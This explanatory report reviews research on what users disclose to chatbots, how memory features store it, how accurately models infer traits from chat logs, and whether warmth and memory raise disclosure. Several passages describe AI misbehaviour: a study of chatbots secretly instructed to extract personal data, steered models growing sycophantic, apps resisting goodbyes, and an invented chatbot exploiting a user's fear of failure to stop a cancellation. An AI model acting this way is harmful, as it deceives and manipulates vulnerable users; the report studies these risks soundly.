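# Intimate chatbot conversations and the power to manipulate they give AI providers

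## What people tell chatbots and who can use it

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. People ask chatbots to draft letters and explain tax forms, and also tell them about a diagnosis, a failing marriage or a vote they are unsure of. Disclosures are the personal information, feelings and experiences that users share with a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot, its provider, usually keeps them. These records help the chatbot tailor its answers to the user, but they could also help the provider, or anyone else who obtains them, to influence or exploit the user. Whether the data would allow this is a separate question from how much it has happened.

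Some chatbots are designed to invite intimate talk. Companion apps, of which Replika and Character.AI are among the best known, are built to act as a friend, partner or confidant. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are offered as assistants for any task, but some people use general chatbots as companions too. Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions, and the members included people who had made a companion out of ChatGPT or Gemini.

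### How many people confide in chatbots

Emotional use of chatbots is common in Britain but mostly infrequent. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, before a four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT (68%), while 5% used AI designed for companionship. In a second British survey, from December 2025, 31% of regular users went to language models for personal and emotional support, and only a small minority talked to characters on companion apps, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and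 companionship from AI* (2026).

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, counts 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". But using a chatbot for entertainment was enough to qualify, and this was the most common qualifying use, at 66%. Within the group, 32% had discussed their feelings or things on their minds with AI in the past six months, and 50% agreed with a looser statement that they use it to talk through personal problems or feelings. That is between 9% and 14% of adult internet users. General chatbots dominated here too, with 83% of the group having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI.

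The habit looks more common among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion. In most of the countries, they were more likely to give that companionship a middling rating than a high or low one.

Looking only at companion apps therefore misses most of the intimate conversations people have with chatbots. People seem to have these conversations without much faith that they are private. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 39% of the companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and one respondent described AI as "my only real buddy that won't betray me." While 73% agreed that they are open and honest with AI, only 31% had "complete" or "a lot of" trust that the conversations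 are private. At least four in ten therefore speak openly without strong trust in that privacy.

### What the provider keeps

The largest part of the record is the chat log, the stored text of the conversations, which is usually tied to an account. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median history contained 75 conversations and 427 prompts. An AI model labeled about 21% of the 179,057 conversations as containing personal health information, and the researchers checked its labels on 200 cases.

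Much of this was mild. Users most often gave their age, sex or occupation as context for a health question, and next most often mentioned diet, exercise or sleep. But about 8% of the health conversations covered topics such as mental health, reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections or drug use, and another 9% named a hospital or a doctor. European law classes health information as "special category data", along with data on sex life, religion, politics and similar matters, and protects it more strictly than most other data.

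Besides the log, a provider may keep memory entries, which are short notes or summaries of past chats. It may also hold a profile of traits that the user stated or the system inferred. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes the information a system has received about someone from what it has inferred. An inference can require very little information. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a user asks for snacks that raise blood sugar less and mentions that their mother has been urging them to cut back on sugar since the mother's doctor put her on metformin, a diabetes drug. The user never mentions diabetes, but a reader can still infer a family history of it on the mother's side.

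The rest of the record identifies the person, so whoever reads a confession also knows whom to contact. An account typically comes with a name and an email address. Each visit exposes the type of browser or device and an IP address, which gives a rough location. Subscribers provide payment details, a phone app can read an exact location if the user allows it, and many people type in where they live.

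### How a memory feature works

A language model bases each reply on its context window, which is all the text the software gives it before it replies. The model does not by itself retain anything about a user between conversations. A memory feature saves some text outside the model and adds it to the context window in later chats.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced how ChatGPT's saved memories come about, using data that 80 users had donated. Suppose a user writes that a job offer has arrived and that they dread making a mess of it. The process then runs like this:

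1. The model processes the message and, if something in it looks useful for future chats, calls an internal tool named "bio".
2. It sends the tool a short sentence about the user. One entry in the study recorded that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions."
3. The tool stores that sentence with the account, separately from the chat.
4. Weeks later the user opens a new chat, perhaps about something else. The provider's software assembles a fresh context window, which, as Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, describe it, combines the provider's instructions, the memories, the current chat and the new message.
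5. The model writes its reply from all of this text at once, the stored sentence included.

In the last step, the system personalises its replies, fitting them to the information it has or infers about the user. This can go well beyond recalling facts. The research system in *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) instructs its model to adapt "wording, tone, examples, and recommendations" to the preferences it finds in memory. A wide range of messages can also be treated as useful. *MemORAI* (2026), another research system, keeps messages that help to build a user profile. Under its instructions, a bare question about photosynthesis qualifies because it indicates something the user wants to learn.

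ChatGPT's memory has since moved away from single notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025 and rebuilt in 2026, that goes through many chats and keeps a running summary of the user. The user doesn't have to ask it to remember anything. The process updates the summary as time passes, so a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. Depending on the user's plan and region, the feature can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

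Users rarely ask ChatGPT to save these entries. Dash and colleagues found an explicit request behind only 4% of 2,050 saved entries, and Zaman and Hoque behind 5% of 7,051. Both teams searched the user's messages for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have missed some unusually worded requests, but hardly enough to change the result. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may save useful details unasked. Under the company's documentation, the system should not proactively remember sensitive information, but Dash and colleagues found special category data in 7% of entries and psychological information, such as fears, wishes and beliefs, in 52%. An AI model labelled the entries and agreed with human readers on the legal categories 74% of the time, so the 7% is a rough figure. Both studies also predate the 2026 rebuild.

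Deleting a ChatGPT chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises users to delete both, and to clear the same information from files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the matter up. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary is incomplete, so they cannot fully check what shapes its replies.

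### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's emotional or cognitive weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. A chatbot that manipulates someone with words is also persuading them, but much persuasion involves no manipulation.

In an invented case, the user with the stored note about fear of failure asks the chatbot whether to accept the job. The chatbot mentions the fear, points out that the user has already done most of the tasks in the job description, and argues for accepting. The user can check that claim and reject the argument. A month later, the user tries to cancel a subscription, and the chatbot replies that people who quit at this stage usually go on to fail, and that it would hate to see that happen to them again. This reply gives the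 user nothing to weigh, and if it works, it is because the user is afraid of failing.

Manipulation differs from fair persuasion in how the message works on the person. A message can use personal data without being manipulative, and it can be manipulative even if it steers someone towards a good decision. An experiment that finds a shift in attitudes of several percentage points has measured persuasion, but someone still has to read the messages to see what produced the shift. Asking users can't replace reading the messages. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 22% of American users of language models said they had felt manipulated, but some of them may have resented an honest argument, and other users may have been manipulated without noticing.

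### Four conditions for manipulation

To manipulate people using their chatbot conversations, an actor needs access to the conversations, the ability to infer something useful from them, a way to reach those people, and a motive. Having all four makes manipulation possible, but does not show that anyone has tried it or that it would work.

| Actor | Access to the record | Ability to infer | Channel to the person | Motive |
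|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Full and continuous | Strong; memory features already do it | The chat itself | Subscriptions, longer use, advertising income |
| Buyer | Whatever the sale includes | Strong, with ordinary AI tools | The app, if the sale includes it; otherwise contact details | Earning back the price |
| Advertiser | Fragments at most, unless the provider shares more | Usually borrowed from the provider | Paid placement | Sales |
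| Thief | A copy of whatever was taken | Strong, with ordinary AI tools | Email or phone, if the copy includes them | Money, sometimes revenge |
| State | Legal orders, purchase or hacking | Strong | Weak, unless it can direct the provider | Policing, intelligence, political influence |

Inference is probably the easiest of the four to obtain. Zaman and Hoque sorted their conversations by health topic using a freely downloadable model on a computing cluster they had access to. A thief could use a similar method to look for debts or affairs. Dash and colleagues adapted open models to imitate ChatGPT's memory entries, and their analysis indicated that creating entries from every message, rather than only those ChatGPT had picked, would reveal even more sensitive information. A raw chat log can therefore be more useful to a manipulator than the memory entries the provider keeps.

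Only the provider routinely has access to users' conversations, the means to draw inferences from them, and a direct channel to the users. That channel is unusually effective because users open it themselves and often come for advice. The provider's motive to manipulate them is more debatable. *Your Companion Chatbot is Feeding on Your Data*, from the campaign group the Center for Humane Technology, describes a loop in which chats improve the model, the improved model holds people's attention better, and people chat more. This gives a provider a reason to prolong conversations, but a weaker reason to exploit one person's particular fear, and it could lose subscribers if users caught it doing so.

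Advertisers have less direct access to conversations. Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbot websites and recorded where the browser sent data. Seventeen sites shared something with an outside company, and 12 loaded advertising services. Three sites (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) passed readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that reconstructs what happens on the screen. Fifteen passed on the chat's web address or identifier, which does not reveal the text by itself. The team ran a single prompt in a browser without tracking protection, so the test shows that such leaks exist but does not measure how much advertisers learn in practice. A simpler option for advertisers is to pay the provider to pick the audience, which does not require seeing any chats.

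A buyer who takes over a working app can keep talking to its users in a voice they already trust, but one who gets only the database has to approach them as a stranger.

A thief gets only the conversations recorded before the theft and has a cruder way to reach the victim than the provider does. The obvious use is extortion by threatening to publish the conversations, which works through fear of a stated consequence and needs little subtlety. A thief who sent a scam message posing as the victim's companion and exploited their loneliness would be manipulating them in the full sense.

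A state can order a provider within its jurisdiction to hand over logs, and it may be able to buy or steal others. Reaching the people who wrote them is harder, unless the state can shape the chatbot's answers or contacts people through its own accounts. But it can also harm people without persuading them, for instance by using what they told a chatbot as grounds to arrest them or refuse them a visa.

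## What donated companion chats reveal about their writers

Outsiders can rarely read companion chats, so researchers have to ask users for copies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, did this with users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to characters that they or other users have created. The characters include romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors and therapists.

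The team recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to be native English speakers who had used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. The 1,131 people who completed the survey spent about ten minutes on it and were paid $4. Of these, 237 also shared chat logs for another $20, providing 464,687 messages from 4,664 sessions. They chose which conversations to share and could delete sensitive passages first. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

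### What people disclosed

The researchers measured disclosure through a survey and the donated chat logs. In the survey, people rated seven statements about how comfortable they were sharing personal thoughts, feelings and experiences with chatbots. For the logs, a language model running on the team's own server sorted each message into one of three levels of disclosure: high for personal, sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content, low for messages in which users mentioned themselves without revealing anything sensitive, and none for the rest. Three human annotators agreed with the model 92% of the time on average.

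Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the donated sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. Among the high-disclosure conversations, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Even without a sophisticated model, a stranger could see from this how to hurt the person who wrote it.

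Some of this material is fiction, though, and it is hard to tell how much. The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* includes a language model's summaries of sample sessions. In one, filed under emotional support, the user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy during an ongoing conflict, which sounds like a character in a story. In another, filed under dark role-play, the user talks about making and selling methamphetamine, "sharing their own experiences". The summary doesn't show whether those experiences are the user's or a character's. The 80.3% therefore probably includes some troubles of invented people.

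### Disclosure and well-being

Between people, opening up tends to go with better well-being. On Character.AI the relationship depended on why people used the app. Leaving out the control variables, such as age and relationship status, the fitted model is:

well-being = 4.43 + 0.08 × D − 0.28 × C − 0.38 × C × D

Here D is the survey score for disclosure, and C is 1 for people who used chatbots mainly for companionship and 0 for everyone else. For everyone else, more disclosure went with very slightly higher reported well-being (a slope of 0.08). For the companionship group, more disclosure went with lower reported well-being (a slope of 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

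This result is less certain than it looks. Only 11.8% of the sample, about 133 people, named companionship as their main reason. When Zhang and colleagues instead identified companionship from the words people used to describe their chatbots, such as "friend" or "partner", the interaction shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. They could not fit the equivalent model using the donated chats. The link between disclosure and low well-being therefore rests entirely on what people reported in a survey.

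The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so it cannot establish cause. The researchers suspect that chatbots cannot share anything of their own in return and may respond badly to emotionally loaded messages (Stanford University, 2026). But people who already feel bad may also seek out companionship and disclose more. For exploitation, the direction of cause matters less than who discloses most. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more willing to disclose, so the most revealing logs may belong disproportionately to people with few others to turn to.

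### Who donated, and how the study corrected for it

Single people had about one and a half times the odds of donating their chats, other things being equal. Donors were more willing to disclose than non-donors, had used the app for longer and reported lower well-being. The supplement's text also describes donors as more intensive users, but its regression table shows that heavier users were less likely to donate.

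The team adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which works in two stages. The first estimates how likely each of the 1,131 people was to donate. The second estimates well-being among the donors and includes a term for unmeasured factors that might affect both donating and well-being.

The correction is probably only partial. Its first equation used time on the app, gender, age and relationship status but left out disclosure, one of the stronger predictors of donating. The method also works best when at least one variable affects donating without directly affecting well-being, but all four variables in the first equation also appear in the well-being equation. The correction doesn't adjust the topic percentages, which describe only the chats that 237 people were willing to share. Those percentages could be too high because donors were unusually open, or too low because donors could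 hold back their worst secrets.

### From three messages to a profile

Most messages contain no confession, but a reader can still combine them. In an invented case, a user sends a chatbot three questions over a month:

1. "What's a quick dinner for one that isn't pasta?"
2. "How do I take a name off a joint phone contract?"
3. "What size bed suits a six-year-old who stays at weekends?"

Each question is harmless by itself. Suppose that 2% of users have recently separated from a partner, and that separated people are 3 times as likely as other users to ask the first question, 8 times as likely to ask the second and 10 times as likely to ask the third. If the clues are independent, the odds of a separation rise from 2:98 to (2 × 3 × 8 × 10):98, or 480:98, a probability of about 83%, even though the user has never mentioned a breakup. A language model can make this kind of inference without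 doing the calculation explicitly, because it has learned similar associations from its training text.

The inference could still be wrong. A recently widowed grandmother also cooks for one, has a joint contract to change and may have a grandchild staying with her.

### How accurate the inferences are

Earlier work used public posts. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate people's personalities from their Facebook status updates. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to guess whether Americans were Republicans or Democrats from posts on non-political subjects. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses, was 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on Debate.org, against 0.5 for random guessing. However, the Reddit users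 were popular commenters in partisan forums and are probably easier to classify than the average voter.

Chatbot histories are a different kind of text, since people mostly write them to get something done. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, had Llama-3.3-70B, a freely downloadable model, guess these traits from the rest, and compared its guesses with survey answers. Their baselines were a conventional classifier trained on features such as word counts and writing style, and a rule that always guesses the largest group.

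| Trait | Language model (F1) | Conventional classifier (F1) | Largest group (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Country was easier to infer because the Brazilians wrote in Portuguese. For at least half of the users whose gender the model settled on correctly, the first 5% of the history was enough. Zaman and Garimella also tried to infer which of three political camps 212 of the Indian users had voted for. ChatGPT logs gave an F1 of 0.52, somewhat better than the same people's Google searches (0.46), but search histories were better for inferring religion and income. On this evidence, chat logs are about as useful for basic profiling as the search data that companies have held for decades.

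Personality is harder to infer. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained models to sort each person into one of three levels on each trait. The models beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Their clearest success was extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, the models would have been right about 48% of the time. The best accuracy for any trait was 61%, and longer histories helped, as Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*.

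Depression was harder still to detect. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared the chat histories of 766 people with their answers to a standard depression questionnaire. As a group, the 195 people with at least moderate symptoms talked about mental health more often than the others (5.7% of conversations against 3.1%) and chatted more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. But the best classifier found only 49% of these 195 people, and only 34% of the people it flagged had such symptoms, compared with 25% if people were flagged at random. In this sample, it would flag roughly 95 people correctly and 184 wrongly.

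No doctor could use such a test, but someone sending out thousands of manipulative messages might be satisfied with it, since a false alarm does them almost no harm. Sehgal and colleagues used a simple statistical classifier based on word categories, so a current language model reading the full conversations could well do better.

Unlike someone who only has the log, a chatbot can also ask questions. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to draw people out. Its personality estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.44 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), guided conversations produced correlations between 0.38 and 0.58, though with just 33 people. When models read transcripts of 555 interviews in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World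 Conversations?* (2025), no correlation exceeded 0.27. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to asking questions, but a provider that wanted a better profile could have its chatbot ask for the missing information.

All of the experiments on real chat histories used conversations with ChatGPT. Companion chats contain more about feelings and relationships, which should make it easier to infer what their writers are like. But they also contain far more role-play, which should make some of those inferences less reliable.

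### How users judge the privacy of these chats

People who use companion apps seem to separate the chatbot from the company behind it. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users, most of them on Replika. Many felt safe telling the companion things they would not tell friends, because it was always available and would not judge them. They were warier of the company. Some held back details, and one described sharing "medium range" secrets but not the deepest ones. Many felt uncertain or powerless about what happened to their data.

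People are less alarmed than one might expect when they see a profile drawn from their chats. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users looked at 215 inferences that a model had made from their own histories. They were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these were wrong, and others were right but were things the user didn't want the system to know or use. Participants were generally comfortable with the provider using such inferences, but much less so with advertisers or outside apps doing so. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 18 of 20 participants agreed that a chart of their values, built from casual chats, was accurate, but 17 worried about companies using the technology. Both samples are tiny and consist of people who agreed to have their chats analysed, who may be less worried about such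 profiles than most people.

### Why a wrong profile can still do harm

The errors in these profiles follow stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of their model's explanations for its guesses and found that it treated technical questions as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American. It classified 165 of 360 women as men. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over, partly because it treated interest in modern software as a sign of youth.

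Users are unlikely to catch all such mistakes even if they see the profile. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, participants rated the AI's description of them and their questionnaire result as equally accurate, even though these differed on two of the five traits.

A chatbot may act on a wrong profile of a user without showing it. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers entered opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Its answers changed with the politics it inferred. A user it misjudged would get advice slanted towards somebody else's views.

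Role-play could lead to worse mistakes. If the methamphetamine conversation was a story, its writer did nothing illegal, but the summary would look like a confession to an employer or police force that obtained nothing else.

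## Whether memory and warmth make people disclose more

A provider decides how warmly its chatbot talks and whether it remembers earlier conversations, and either choice could lead users to reveal more about themselves. Comparing users of different apps can't show whether it does, because people who want to confide in someone may choose the warmer app. Two large trials avoided this problem by assigning people to chatbots at random. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, varied both warmth and memory over four weeks. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested two kinds of personalisation over five days.

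### How a steering vector sets the dose of warmth

In the four-week trial, people talked to Llama-3.1-70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday. Of the 2,028 who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. The researchers assigned each person a chatbot with one of five levels of relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and interest in the user's life. They also assigned each person either emotional topics (health, career and relationships) or debates about British policy, and a chatbot with or without memory. For the memory group, another model summarised each conversation, and the chatbot received the summaries with an instruction to use them.

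The five levels came from a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it picks the next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at a chosen layer. To find theirs, Kirk and colleagues generated thousands of pairs of replies, one inviting a bond and the other avoiding it. They left the model itself alone and adjusted only the vector, until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. A single multiplier, λ, then sets the dose:

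new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

Suppose two of the activations are 2.0 and 5.0, and the matching entries in the vector are 0.4 and −0.2. At λ = 0.5 the activations become 2.2 and 4.9, and at λ = −1 they become 1.6 and 5.2. The trial used values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

The trial steered its models instead of using the simpler method of writing "be friendly" in their instructions, because users can talk a model out of its instructions. The team tested this with simulated users who asked the chatbot to act like a close friend or more like a tool. Models with only written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models moved by less than 0.25, although this test used stronger doses of steering than the trial did.

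At higher doses, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it was more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Some of the trial's apparent effects of warmth may therefore be effects of sycophancy.

### Warmth, topic and disclosure

Each Friday, participants rated statements from 0 to 100. The disclosure statement was "I felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts with this AI." The reliance measure combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and having used its information or advice. The table shows the average effects in percentage points (pp).

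| Outcome | Warm rather than cold chatbot | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort with disclosing | +2.47 | +6.66 |

Warmth also raised separation distress by 6.04 percentage points, measured as agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week."

Kirk and colleagues corrected all of these results for multiple tests. Of twenty tests for effects that don't exist, about one will on average pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a correction sets a stricter standard when there are many tests. The effect of warmth on disclosure only just passed (p = 0.040).

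The effect is also small, given how different the chatbots were. The researchers compared the two warm settings with the two cold ones, and few providers sell a deliberately cold chatbot. On their scale, the median model released in 2025 was already at about λ = 0.28. Making a typical chatbot warmer would probably add less than 2.47 pp, and too much warmth could backfire, since attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1. People were also fairly comfortable disclosing overall. Their disclosure ratings averaged 68.2 across all conditions, well above the ratings for the other signs of attachment.

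Topic affected disclosure more than warmth did, and its effect grew. The gap between emotional and political conversations widened from 4.15 percentage points in the first week to 9.26 in the fourth. Part of this gap comes from the question itself, because people debating policy have fewer personal thoughts to share. The gap could also have widened because the political group became less comfortable, rather than because the emotional group opened up. Still, a provider can easily choose the subject, and people will say more about their marriage if a chatbot asks how it is going.

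### Attachment without much enjoyment

Over the four weeks, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 percentage points a week, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The feeling of being understood fell by 1.70 percentage points a week. Warm chatbots became less engaging over time, while people slowly came to like the cold ones more.

About 23% of participants came to enjoy the chatbot less while missing it more. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as a possible early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 11 people given a warm chatbot and emotional topics, instead of a cold one and policy debates, one more person would show it. "Dependency" is a strong word for sadness reported on a questionnaire, but a provider would still benefit from the pattern, because people who keep coming back add to its record of their conversations whether or not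 they enjoy them.

The researchers also measured behavior by letting participants either leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, whereas some companion apps resist goodbyes. Of the participants, 44% chose to say goodbye, about twice the rate in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the month of use may not explain the whole difference. Within the four-week trial, warm chatbots did not get significantly more farewells than cold ones.

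### Memory did little, although people noticed it

Kirk and colleagues describe the effects of memory as mostly null. Memory had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional health. But people with the memory version saw it as slightly more of a friend than a tool (+2.98 pp) and said AI seemed somewhat more conscious (+4.53 pp).

People noticed the memory feature. Asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, those who had the feature gave an average rating of 83.6, compared with 33.0 for those without it. Among chatbots without memory, however, warm ones scored 13.2 points higher on this question than cold ones. A friendly manner apparently makes people feel somewhat remembered, so actual memory may add less.

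A much smaller study suggests the same distinction between having a memory and seeming to have one. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk to a voice chatbot for about five minutes a day over ten days. When students felt more remembered in one session, they tended to feel more comfortable disclosing in the next. Every student had the same memory feature, so the differences were in how well it seemed to work. Students who had enjoyed a session, or felt familiar with the chatbot, also felt more remembered the next time. The harm from bad memory may outweigh the benefit of good memory. One student stopped trying to build a relationship after the chatbot forgot their cat's name, and used it for speaking practice instead.

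### Five days of personalised advice

Akbulut and colleagues ran a trial mainly about personalisation. The 992 people in the analysis each had five daily conversations of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships with other people. The control group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions. The memory group's chatbot received a running summary of each person's earlier chats. The survey group's chatbot started with a profile of each person, which another model had written from a long questionnaire about personality, values, work, health and recent life events. The survey group's setup is closer to what a company could do with a profile it had bought or collected elsewhere.

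The table shows how the personalised groups differed from the control group. The effect size d is the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread in people's answers, and researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Memory group | Survey group | Corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | No difference | No difference | Yes |
| Self-reported disclosure | No difference | No difference | Yes |
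| Impossible suggestions accepted | No difference | No difference | Yes |
| Disclosures counted in the chats | Faster growth (d = 0.08 per session) | No clear difference | No |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | More (d = 0.17) | No clear difference | No |
| Willingness to act on advice, first day | Lower (d = −0.35) | Lower (d = −0.41) | No |

The researchers preregistered the corrected outcomes. The others are exploratory, and with so many measures, one or two could easily be flukes.

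The null results don't rule out small effects either. The team planned for 380 people in each group, to detect differences of about d = 0.30, but ended up with roughly 330. The trial could have missed an effect half that size, which would hardly matter to any one user but could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

People's view of the chatbot did change from one day to the next, in every group. Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of the conversation's intimacy or depth rose by 0.11. Both results remained statistically significant after correction. By the end, participants also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with AI.

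Repeated use may not be the only reason people disclosed more as the trial went on. The trial's first daily topic was what makes a healthy relationship, the fourth was a time when someone had hurt the participant, and the fifth was a difficult conversation they needed to have. People would probably have said more personal things on the fourth day than on the first even to a chatbot they had just met. But in the student study, where conversation was open-ended, comfort with disclosing also rose over the ten days, which suggests that repeated use does play some part.

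### Why counted and reported disclosure can differ

Akbulut and colleagues counted disclosures by having a Gemini model split users' messages into short statements and pick out feelings, opinions, personal experiences and facts about the user. The count, averaged across sessions, was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052, corrected for comparisons between the three groups). The count also grew faster in the memory group (p = 0.011, uncorrected). But the two groups gave similar answers when asked how deep their conversations had been and how much they had disclosed.

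Both findings can be true because the count includes disclosures that don't make a conversation feel intimate. Mentioning a preference for red wine would add one to the count, just as confessing to adultery would. Compared with the control group, the memory group mainly disclosed more opinions and personal experiences. A chatbot that remembers a user's argument with a sister can ask about it the next day, and the answer will contain several new details without feeling like a new confession.

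People may also fail to notice how much they disclose when the conversation feels natural. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots, most of which had secret instructions to collect personal data. Some of these asked bluntly, some offered help first, and others showed empathy and shared stories about other people while asking. The empathetic chatbots obtained more personal data than ordinary ones, yet participants trusted them just as much and found their questions just as relevant.

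The blunt and help-first chatbots obtained even more data, but much of it was less reliable. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to one of those two kinds of chatbot and only four to an empathetic one. Warmth therefore seems to make people more truthful as well as more forthcoming, which a survey of only how comfortable they felt would not show. The conversations were short and most often yielded details such as age, hobbies and country, so the experiment doesn't show that people would reveal their worst secrets as easily.

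### Taking the chatbot's advice

A chatbot can use what people disclose to influence them only if they listen to it. Personalisation seemed to make people slightly less willing to listen at first. After the first day of the DeepMind trial, both personalised groups agreed less than the control group that they would act on the chatbot's advice. Willingness then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, which had closed about half of its gap with the control group by the fifth day.

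Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This could explain the survey group's reaction, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. It did have long instructions on personalising its replies, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may have caused the difference. If so, the early resistance has little to do with people feeling that the chatbot knows them.

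The evidence that memory later made people more receptive is also weak. It comes from a task at the end of the study, in which participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip and expected a bonus for each one that would work. They could open a window with 20 suggestions from an AI assistant, half of them plausible, such as resetting a router, and half supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. On average, the memory group took about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, and no more of the impossible ones. Taking good suggestions is sensible, so this is little evidence that memory made people easier to exploit. The list also wrongly counted a replacement compass needle as impossible, though a magnetised paperclip can serve as one.

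People often follow a chatbot's personal advice without a long relationship. In Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a trial with 2,302 people in Britain, 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice. For severe problems and high-stakes recommendations the figure was 60%, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. These figures are self-reported, and much of the advice may have matched what people already meant to do. Even so, it isn't clear that a provider would need months of stored conversations to get someone to follow bad advice.

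### What weeks of testing can't show about years of use

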